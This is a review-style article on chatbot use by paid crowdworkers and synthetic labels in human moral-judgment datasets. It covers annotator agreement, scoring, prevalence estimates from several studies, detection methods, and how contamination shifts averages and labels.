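# Language model use by crowdworkers and the synthetic replacement of human moral annotations

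## How human moral judgments are collected, and where a language model can enter

A dataset of human moral judgments pairs short descriptions of actions with people's judgments of those actions. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train models on these datasets to bring the models' answers to moral questions closer to people's answers. They also use the datasets to test how often a model's verdict matches the human one. Both uses assume that people made the judgments. That assumption has become less reliable since chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, because models now produce some of the material in these datasets, sometimes as researchers planned and sometimes without their knowledge. How much this matters depends on the step at which the model's output enters the process.

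### From a scenario to a label

Most of the judgments come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Anyone who assigns a label or rating to an item, crowdworker or expert, is an annotator. Take an invented item:

*Dana promised her brother that she would help him move house on Saturday. On Friday a friend offers her a concert ticket for the same day. She tells her brother that she is ill and goes to the concert.*

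A researcher asks five annotators whether Dana did something wrong and how wrong it was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The last column gives the reason each annotator had in mind, which most such tasks don't collect.

| Annotator | Verdict | Rating | Unrecorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 6 | She lied to someone who relied on her |
| B | wrong | 6 | Family comes before a concert |
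| C | wrong | 5 | She could have asked him to let her off |
| D | not wrong | 2 | He can easily find someone else |
| E | not wrong | 1 | A small lie spares his feelings |

The majority vote is "wrong", three to two. The dataset records only "wrong" as the reference label, which is treated as correct when a model is later scored. It doesn't record how close the vote was or who dissented. Averaging the ratings also loses information. The mean is 4.0, a rating that none of the five annotators gave, and five annotators who all gave a lukewarm 4 would have produced the same mean.

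A close vote also makes the label easy to change. If annotator C had answered the other way, the reference label would be "not wrong". When all five annotators agree, three would have to change their answers to change the label. A single chatbot answer among five can therefore decide the label on a contested item but not on a clear one.

### The datasets of 2020 and their successors

Later work keeps returning to three datasets from 2020. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and others relabelled them, and a scenario was typically kept only if four of five agreed. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a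 blender at 5am", in response to 104,000 one-line situations from Reddit, an advice column and a corpus of everyday stories. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) took some 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and used the forum members' verdicts as the judgments.

Social Chemistry 101 relied on only 137 workers, an average of more than 2,100 rules per worker. The workers had to pass a quiz, a manual review, and a trial period in which the researchers read everything they wrote. These checks tested whether rules followed the guidelines, which a chatbot's answers could do today. For most rules, only one worker made the detailed judgments about how bad an action is or how many people would agree. Forbes and colleagues did collect annotations from 50 workers per rule for a set of 400 rules, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and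 Moral Norms?* (2025) used the same set five years later to study language models.

Annotators who labeled data in 2020 could not have asked ChatGPT, an assurance that no new collection can give. But the 2020 datasets have been public for years, and newer models may have trained on them, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. A researcher who wants unseen test items has to collect new judgments, without being sure whether a person or a language model made them.

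The method has hardly changed. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) followed the ETHICS procedure to build *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence and proposed its label, three or four others voted on whether the label fitted, and the researchers discarded items on which the votes split. That rule would probably have excluded Dana's story. Lourie and colleagues instead published the count of every verdict along with the winning one, because they found many situations to be "naturally divisive". Their approach also limits how often a model can be expected to agree with an annotator. On Dana's item, a predictor that knew the exact split and always answered "wrong" would match a randomly chosen annotator only three times in five.

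### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between annotators is the percentage of pairs who gave the same verdict. Five annotators form ten pairs, and four of those pairs agreed on Dana's item (A with B, A with C, B with C, D with E), so pairwise agreement is 40%.

Raw percentages can mislead, because people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a family of statistics that subtract the agreement expected from chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide written for medical research, gives the general form:

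$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 scenarios. If each says "wrong" half the time, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. But if each says "wrong" 90% of the time, chance would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 80 matches give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

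Annotator agreement in JETHICS, measured by kappa, varied widely with the kind of question. It was 0.78 for whether a duty fits a social role, 0.59 for whether an action expresses a character trait, and only 0.18 for which of two situations brings more well-being. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low figure to the subjectivity of well-being, and argue that the dataset did not suffer because they had removed the items with serious disagreement. That defence is fair, but removing those items limits what a score on the dataset means. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 93% accuracy in the well-being category, where people agreed least, but this measures only how often it matched people on the questions that remained.

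### Scoring a model against the labels

A common score for a model's verdicts is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances two kinds of error. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the reference label is "wrong" for 20 of them. A model answers "wrong" on 25 scenarios, and 15 of those match the reference. Its precision, the share of its "wrong" answers that match, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the 20 that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

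$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Plain accuracy would look better, at 85%, but a model that always answered "not wrong" would reach 80% with an F1 of 0.

The calculation takes the reference labels as given. The model in this example answered "wrong" on ten scenarios where the reference label was "not wrong". Suppose five of those ten labels came from three-to-two votes. If one annotator in each majority had answered "wrong" instead, the five labels would flip, precision and recall would both become 0.80, and F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 with no change in the model. If those annotators had copied their answers from a chatbot, the score would have risen because the reference labels had moved closer to a language model's answers.

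### Why the labels matter

Training on such labels affects the moral principles a model shows. The developers of Delphi, a language model for moral questions, fine-tuned it on five moral benchmarks, which means they continued its training on those examples. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports research in which the fine-tuned Delphi showed principles in line with liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy above community.

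*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published between 2020 and mid-2025. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd annotations or expert judgment. Researchers assessed whether a verdict was at least reasonable, whatever the reference label, in only 10. The survey also describes an "emerging trend" of researchers using generative models to supply the judgments or extend existing datasets, which means that models now help write some of the standards used to test them.

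Snoswell and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if humans produced every label. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that when they do, there is no single correct answer for a label to record. Someone has to combine the differing judgments, but different methods give different results, and nothing settles which method is right. The combined result may also be incoherent. Suppose three annotators agree that Dana acted wrongly if and only if her promise still bound her and she had no good excuse. The first thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the promise bound her but the concert was a good enough excuse. The third thinks the concert was not a good enough excuse but the promise had lapsed. A majority then believes that the promise bound her, a majority believes that she had no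 good excuse, and a majority believes that she did nothing wrong, which contradicts the rule all three accept.

They propose asking whether a model behaves as a reasonable person would, instead of looking for the correct verdict. Such a model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This seems right for items like Dana's. It is less convincing where nearly everyone agrees, and the survey makes an exception for extreme cases. Human data is still needed to find out where the acceptable range ends, and an obvious place to look is the spread of people's actual verdicts, which a majority vote discards.

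The objection does limit what a reference label can establish. Takeshita and Rzepka concede that in their own dataset, agreement among three or four people cannot show that an action is morally right. A label can still record what some people thought. But if the answers did not come from people, even that claim fails unless there is separate evidence that the substitute tracks what people would have said.

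### Four routes for model output

A model can enter the process at four points, and Dana's item will do to illustrate them.

1. The worker. Annotator C pastes the story into a chatbot and submits its answer, or lets that answer shape her own. This is an AI-assisted submission, and it reaches the researcher looking like any other.
2. The suggested label. The researcher runs a model over the items first, and each annotator sees its proposal, "wrong", on the screen before deciding whether to accept it.
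3. The scenario. A model writes the story about Dana, which makes it a synthetic scenario. People still judge it, but the model has settled what they are judging and which details they get to see.
4. The label. A model gives the verdict or the rating itself, and the researcher stores this synthetic label beside the human ones or in place of them.

Researchers usually don't want a language model to enter by the first route. The other three routes are design decisions that a careful researcher will document in the paper, but someone who later downloads the dataset may never read that documentation.

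A study that avoids AI-generated answers in crowd data may still depend on a language model elsewhere. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, call comparison with human responses the "gold standard" for this kind of testing, but they worry about AI-generated answers in crowd data. They also reject the usual substitute, a second model acting as judge, because they would first have to know that the judge has the moral sensitivity being tested. Their method needs no new labels. They ask a model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then add irrelevant details to the case and check whether the list keeps the same meaning. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the 4,532 cases from which the researchers selected the 1,000 they used. A model could also make the same mistakes in both lists, so the researchers rely on earlier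 studies comparing models with people to support their premise that models read the original cases correctly.

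## How often paid annotators use chatbots

Estimates of chatbot use in paid online tasks range from 1% to more than 80%, and much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted. Worker-level prevalence is the share of workers who have ever used a chatbot on a task. Submission-level prevalence is the share of all completed tasks in which a chatbot supplied or shaped an answer. A worker who once asked ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph counts fully towards the first measure but hardly affects the second. Submission-level prevalence is harder to measure, but it matters more for a dataset of moral judgments because it is closer to the contamination share, the fraction of supposedly human labels that came from a model.

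### Asking the workers

The simplest way to measure chatbot use is to ask workers about it. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants in a survey said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the participants were about 800 Prolific workers, and the researchers promised them that admitting use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they used chatbots sometimes, and fewer than a tenth very frequently, so most of the 34% reported only occasional use.

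Some workers will deny using a chatbot, and a few may falsely say they used one. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, saw signs of both. At the end of a survey, they asked participants whether they had used AI and told them the answer would not affect their payment. All 150 Prolific participants said no, although recordings of their copying and pasting suggested that five had. On MTurk, 38.8% said yes, but Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these people were clicking at random.

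A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without revealing who did, which removes the risk of admitting it. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and ask each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI on a study". If the average count is 1.20 in the first group and 1.34 in the second, the difference implies that about 14% of people counted the sensitive statement.

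Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, using a direct question for some and a list experiment for the rest. Of the 504 asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help with a Prolific study. The list experiment, with the other 1,996 workers, gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that fear kept workers from admitting AI use when asked directly. The list experiment gave workers more privacy but was less precise. Its 95% confidence interval was wider (9.7% to 18.7%, against 8.7% to 14.3%) even with four times as many people. It also can't correct for workers who have forgotten using a chatbot, or who don't think that checking one answer counts as help.

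### Judging the text

Researchers who don't ask workers whether they used a chatbot usually judge by how an answer reads. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot answers in their data. This figure counts researchers rather than answers, so noticing a single odd answer among hundreds is enough for a researcher to be included. The share also varies with experience, rising to 60% among researchers with more than five years.

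These 44 researchers most often named an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion as signals, each cited by 64% of them. Speed may be a poor guide. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Style was a better guide in that two raters who read every response mostly agreed with the copy-and-paste recordings, but they did not suspect 11 participants who were flagged from the recordings, and they suspected six who were not.

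A text classifier, a program trained to tell human from machine writing, does the same job automatically, and one produced the best-known early estimate. In June 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They first tried a commercial detector, GPTZero, but it recognised only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on 128 human summaries from an earlier run of the task, the 16 original abstracts, and 320 ChatGPT summaries. It classified 99% of test examples correctly.

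They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries. It rated 21 (46%) as more likely machine-written than not, including 15 (33% of the total) with a predicted probability of at least 98%. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals are wide, from 20% to 45% even for the 33% estimate.

Keystroke recordings provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers had typed five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, it labelled ten as machine-written. The recordings alone would have been misleading, because workers had pasted something into the other 41 summaries, often phrases from the abstract.

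Veselovsky and colleagues chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, and they doubted that the figure would apply to tasks less suited to a chatbot. Their method also could not detect chatbot use in moral verdicts, because an annotator who reads a chatbot's opinion of Dana and clicks "wrong" leaves no prose to classify.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Every detector misses some chatbot answers and flags some human ones. If researchers know how often it does each, they can correct the total. Let $p$ be the true share of AI-assisted submissions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of assisted submissions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unassisted ones that it flags by mistake. The flagged share $f$ combines the two groups:

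$$f = p \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - p) \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{f - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of assisted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it flags 12% of a dataset, the true share of assisted submissions is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%.

The correction matters most when use is rare. If only 1% of submissions were assisted, the same detector would flag 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%. A researcher who reported that figure uncorrected would overstate chatbot use almost sixfold, and about 85% of the submissions she flagged would be unassisted. To correct the figure, she would need a very accurate estimate of the false positive rate. If she used 6% instead of the true 5%, the formula would give a share slightly below zero.

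Researchers measure a detector's false positive and false negative rates on texts whose origin they know, and real submissions may differ from those texts. Veselovsky and colleagues trained their classifier on human examples from the same task, an advantage most detectors lack. But all the machine examples came from ChatGPT responding to the task's instructions, so the classifier might have missed workers who used another chatbot or rewrote a chatbot's output.

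### Recording keystrokes and pastes

A survey page can record what a participant types, copies and pastes, but it is hard to decide what counts as suspicious. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. Many of those participants' answers looked machine-written, but people also copy a word to look it up or paste a sentence they wrote elsewhere.

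Xu and Malkin used a narrower rule in their July and August 2025 survey of 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who had both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words of outside text. They also flagged anyone who had pasted at least once for every open-ended question, which catches people who give the chatbot a screenshot, and anyone who admitted to using AI. In the standard five-minute version, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. In a ten-minute version on Prolific, they flagged 2%.

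These groups were small. The 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. On MTurk, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been working together, so the 49 responses may not reflect 49 separate decisions to use a chatbot. Even so, the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

All the participants had approval rates above 98%, meaning researchers had accepted nearly all their past work, but on MTurk this evidently guaranteed very little.

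This method's main weakness for moral data is that pasting reveals help only with written answers. An annotator who photographs a multiple-choice question, asks a chatbot and clicks the option it recommends pastes nothing. They may switch browser tabs, but people do that for many reasons. When Xu and Malkin tried to predict their flagged participants from frequent tab switching alone, the F1 score was only 0.545.

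### Matching chat histories to completed tasks

Sehgal and colleagues came closest to observing workers directly. In an earlier study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. In summer 2026 the researchers asked the same people for their Prolific records, without telling them they had been invited because of the earlier donation. Of the 425 who agreed, 408 had usable records. These covered 712,930 submissions across more than 127,000 studies from December 2022 to February 2026.

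Workers sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 submissions, 1.76% of the total. This count includes messages regardless of their content, so it is an upper limit on the ChatGPT use that these histories could reveal. The researchers then used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify the exchanges by whether ChatGPT had answered any part of the study or materially contributed to an answer. The model identified such help in 7,100 submissions, 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The study's lead author checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and reached the same classification as the model on 88, a kappa of 0.76.

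By contrast, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would fall to 0.40%. These figures imply that even those 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5 or 6% of their own submissions.

Help was also usually brief within a task. Workers had just one exchange with ChatGPT in 40% of assisted submissions. In the rest, the median time between the first and last messages was 29% of the time spent on the task.

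Assisted submissions often included the kinds of answers that moral datasets use. In 55% of them, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. In 53%, it supplied a response in a bounded format, meaning a choice, rating or exact answer. The categories overlap because many submissions contained several kinds of response. Paste logs and text classifiers would miss much of this use, and Prolific's optional detector of chatbot answers screens only open-ended questions.

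Researchers approved 99.6% of chatbot-assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions visibly prohibited AI and the researcher had made a decision about payment. The chat histories rarely showed a study's AI policy, so it is unclear whether most assisted submissions broke the rules.

The 1% estimate has several weaknesses, some of which could make it too low and others too high. It covers one platform and one chatbot, and 76.5% of the workers said they used another AI service more than once a month, so it could miss a good deal of use. Even if they had used other services three times as often as ChatGPT, though, the total would be only about 4%. Restricting the study to weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the figure, because only about 63% of Prolific workers in the survey sample used it that often. The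 712,930 submissions include some that workers abandoned or were screened out of, which makes the rate lower than it would be for completed tasks alone. The histories also include only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show how much of it workers submitted.

If 68% of weekly users had ever used ChatGPT on a study, and 63% of workers are weekly users, then at least 43% of all workers should have said so in the survey. Only 11% to 14% did, even when the list experiment hid their individual answers. This may be partly because the donors were unusually experienced, with an average of about 1,750 recorded submissions each, and someone who used ChatGPT for only one of them may have forgotten. The classifier's mistakes could also inflate the 68%, since one false positive anywhere in a worker's history counts that worker as a user. Asking whether workers have ever used a chatbot is therefore a poor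 way to estimate how much of a dataset came from one.

### The dispute over autonomous agents

Much of the public alarm has concerned AI agents, programs that can open and complete a survey without a person. In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in *PNAS* showing that an agent he had built could pass standard survey checks. He called the threat to online surveys potentially "existential". However, his agent answered his own survey and did not have to get past a recruitment platform's defences. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, compared this to robbing a piggy bank instead of a bank vault.

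In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning about bots to behavioural experiments in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* Patterns in response times led them to suggest that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed their data, compared them with data collected offline on a similar task, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. Van der Stigchel's group accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but kept the general warning and supported it with videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

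Researchers had mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, two researchers attributed more than 97% of the responses in an MTurk sample to bots, largely because the answers were so poor. Litman's team later tested MTurk respondents with a history of bad data by showing them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant. The respondents gave the Indian name 96% of the time, and some later appeared on video calls, which showed that they were people, probably in India.

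Westwood and a co-author, Samuel Frederick, replied to Van der Stigchel and colleagues with an audit of one platform. They used typing speed and pasting to detect AI and, according to Sehgal and colleagues, assumed that 4.4% of responses were AI-assisted when they estimated its effect. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that this line of work ran together three things, though evidence of one is not evidence of the others: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that fills in a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform and finds surveys by itself. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his agent's code and that the audit did not include its survey questions or sampling method. *PNAS* rejected the reply. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues include a Prolific employee and a former adviser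 to the company.

The point about definitions seems right. A person copying from a chatbot would also type fast and paste text, so the audit could not show that agents were present.

The largest attempt to count agents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), also has a conflict of interest. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% of responses on every other platform. The detected responses were of low quality, more like the work of scripted bots than of language models, which outperformed people when they took the same survey.

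Prolific funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody could verify the result while outside researchers had no access to the detector. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since cited the findings in an open letter to argue that on the platforms researchers actually use, the threat is "more hypothetical than empirical".

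In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had completed. With a sample of 124, the false positive rate could still be up to about 2.4%, so if the detector flagged 1% of surveys in a study, humans could have completed all of them. The test also doesn't show how well the detector would catch agents built to evade it.

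An independent study makes Westwood's objection less important. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) assembled five tests to detect AI agents and published their data and materials. When they gave the tests to 211 people in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The commercial agents they tested with simple instructions all failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk.

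Applying the correction formula with a false positive rate of 2.4% and a true positive rate of 100% gives an estimate of (0.060 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or 3.7%, for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant, so the true figure for Prolific could be zero. Online workers may also fail without using an agent, for example by pasting in an answer they had looked up. The results match those of Gordon and colleagues on which platform has the problem, but the MTurk estimate is more than twice theirs.

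One custom agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would run it for profit unless the cost fell below the payment.

### Why 1% and 35% can both be right

The table brings the estimates together. The last four rows are about agents, and the others mostly about people getting help.

| Source | Platform | Task | Unit | Method | Estimate |
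|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | MTurk | Summarising medical abstracts | Submissions | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky's 2025 follow-up, cited by Rilla and colleagues | Prolific | Summarising text, after a request not to use AI | Workers on one task | Text classifier | Up to 24% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | Workers, ever | Direct question | 34% |
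| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Five-minute privacy survey | Workers on one task | Paste logs and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | Same survey | Workers on one task | Paste logs and self-report | 83.7% |
| Westwood and Frederick, cited by Sehgal and colleagues | One platform | Survey | Responses | Typing speed and pasting | 4.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | Workers, ever | Direct question | 11.3% |
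| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | Workers, ever | List experiment | 14.2% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | Weekly ChatGPT users, ever | Chat histories | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Chat histories | 1.0% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Platforms other than MTurk | Test survey | Responses from agents | Prolific's detector | At most 1% |
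| Gordon and colleagues | MTurk | Test survey | Responses from agents | Prolific's detector | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | Test survey | Responses failing an agent test | Five tests | 6.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MTurk | Test survey | Responses failing an agent test | Five tests | 41.0% |

If 100 workers each complete 100 tasks, they make 10,000 submissions. If 30 of them use a chatbot for one task each and five use one for 14 tasks each, then 1% of submissions are chatbot-assisted, although 35% of the workers have used a chatbot. Neither percentage can be worked out from the other without knowing how use is spread among the workers.

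Now suppose that 300 of the 10,000 submissions were long writing tasks, and that all the chatbot use happened there. A researcher who studied only those tasks would report a rate of 33%. Real use is not confined to writing tasks, since Sehgal and colleagues found as much help with bounded answers as with free text. But the type of task clearly matters. Lin (2026) reviews the evidence in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* and puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. The high estimates for Prolific mostly come from such tasks, or from asking workers about them.

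Annotators' chatbot use varies more by platform than over time. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase over more than three years, even though chatbots became far more capable and more widely used in that period. MTurk has the highest figures for chatbot use in every comparison, but it stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, so its problems now mainly affect existing datasets.

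### What this implies for moral judgments

None of these studies measured chatbot use on a moral judgment task, so any rate for such tasks is an inference. The closest evidence comes from a question at the end of Zhang and colleagues' survey about how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the agent tests rated it more acceptable than those who passed (2.47 against 1.04 on average). This shows that suspect responses can appear in ethical ratings and differ from the rest. But because the question was about the behaviour under suspicion, it is a poor guide to how often people use chatbots for moral judgment tasks.

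Sehgal and colleagues probably have moral judgments among their 127,000 studies, but they don't report them separately. They found that 55% of assisted submissions involved subjective answers, but the rate of assistance on subjective tasks also depends on how common those tasks are. The rate would be about 0.8% if 70% of all submissions asked for something subjective (1.00% × 0.55 / 0.70), and about 1.8% if only 30% did. For a short task on Prolific in which people read a story and click a verdict, about 1 or 2% seems the best guess. The main reason to guess higher is that people may use other chatbots.

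Estimates of chatbot use approach a third for the kind of text that workers wrote for ETHICS, JETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. If a researcher repeated those writing tasks today, the resulting dataset could contain mostly human verdicts on partly synthetic scenarios.

The difference between the estimates matters in practice for verdicts. If 1% of labels came from a chatbot and were spread at random, about 5% of items with five annotators would contain at least one. That share would rise to 34% of items if 8% of labels came from a chatbot, and to 87% if 34% did. The labels probably aren't spread at random, because a few workers account for most of the use. In a pool as small as the 137 workers of Social Chemistry 101, the share of chatbot labels would depend heavily on whether one or two habitual users happened to be included, and a researcher couldn't determine that from an average across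 all of Prolific.

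## What chatbot answers do to the data, and what reduces them

The damage depends on both the share of labels that came from chatbots and how far the chatbots' answers differ from people's. A short calculation combines the two.

### The arithmetic of contamination

Let $c$ be the contamination share. Suppose people's ratings of a scenario average $\mu_H$ and the ratings that came from chatbots average $\mu_M$. A researcher who can't tell them apart observes the average

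$$\mu_{obs} = (1-c)\,\mu_H + c\,\mu_M$$

which differs from the human average by $c$ times the gap between the two. The spread of the ratings changes as well. If $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the human and chatbot ratings, the observed variance is

$$\sigma_{obs}^2 = (1-c)\,\sigma_H^2 + c\,\sigma_M^2 + c(1-c)(\mu_M-\mu_H)^2$$

The first two terms combine the spread within each group. The third adds spread because the groups have different averages.

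Suppose people's ratings of Dana's lie average 4.0 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and chatbots' ratings are stricter and more uniform, with an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Contamination share | Observed average | Observed standard deviation | Ratings needed before chance error is as small as the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 1% | 4.01 | 1.50 | about 22,400 |
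| 10% | 4.10 | 1.46 | about 214 |
| 40% | 4.40 | 1.30 | about 11 |

Chance alone puts a sample's average off by roughly the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. More ratings reduce that error but not the shift from contamination. With 1% contamination, the shift is negligible in nearly any moral dataset. With 10%, it is still too small to detect on a single item with five ratings, but the average across 1,000 such items would be off by nearly five times the chance error. This assumes chatbots are stricter on every item. If they are stricter on some and more lenient on others, the shifts cancel in the overall average, but the individual items are still wrong.

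On a scale from 1 to 7, the average human and chatbot ratings can't differ by more than six points, so if chatbots give 1% of the answers, they can shift the overall average by at most 0.06. The researcher doesn't need to know how chatbots would rate the items to calculate this limit.

The observed spread falls in this example, which makes people look more united than they are, but it can also rise. If the gap were two points instead of one, 10% contamination would increase the standard deviation from 1.50 to 1.55, and a researcher might mistake the difference between people and chatbots for moral disagreement among people.

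Suppose 60% of people would call Dana's lie wrong, chatbots always answer "not wrong", and the label is the majority vote of five annotators chosen at random. The label is "wrong" 68% of the time if nobody in the annotator pool uses a chatbot, 67% if 1% do, 57% if 10% do, and 25% if 40% do, which reverses the usual label. On an item that 95% of people would call wrong, the label is still "wrong" 98% of the time if 10% of the pool use a chatbot.

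Lower levels of chatbot use can still distort comparisons between groups, because some groups use chatbots more than others. Zulkey reports that in a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, people were more likely to say they had used AI writing help if they were newer to Prolific or identified as male, Black, Republican or college-educated. If chatbots supplied 20% of one group's ratings and 5% of another's, and their ratings differed from human ratings by one point on average, two groups that agree would appear to differ by 0.15 points.

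Lin recommends "contamination-aware sensitivity analyses", which means repeating an analysis under different assumptions about contamination. Rearranging the first formula gives a simple version:

$$\mu_H = \frac{\mu_{obs} - c\,\mu_M}{1-c}$$

A researcher can run several chatbots over the items to estimate $\mu_M$, then try values of $c$ from 1% to 10% and check whether the conclusion still holds. The estimate of $\mu_M$ is the weak point, because workers may have used other chatbots, worded the question differently or changed the answer before submitting it.

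### Higher scores and weaker experiments

Researchers also use moral scenarios in experiments, for example to test whether people judge Dana less harshly when her brother has plenty of other helpers. They measure the effect as the difference between the average ratings of the two versions of the scenario, usually in standard deviations. If chatbots give the same rating to both versions, contamination multiplies the difference by $1-c$.

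Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, estimated the size of this problem using keystroke data from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A program in the survey page flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer required. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to judge whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that appeared to come from a chatbot or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. That is close to the 8% that Xu and Malkin flagged on the same platform.

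These participants outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. They were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, possibly because some were answering on someone else's behalf. Their answers to questionnaire items designed to measure the same thing were less consistent.

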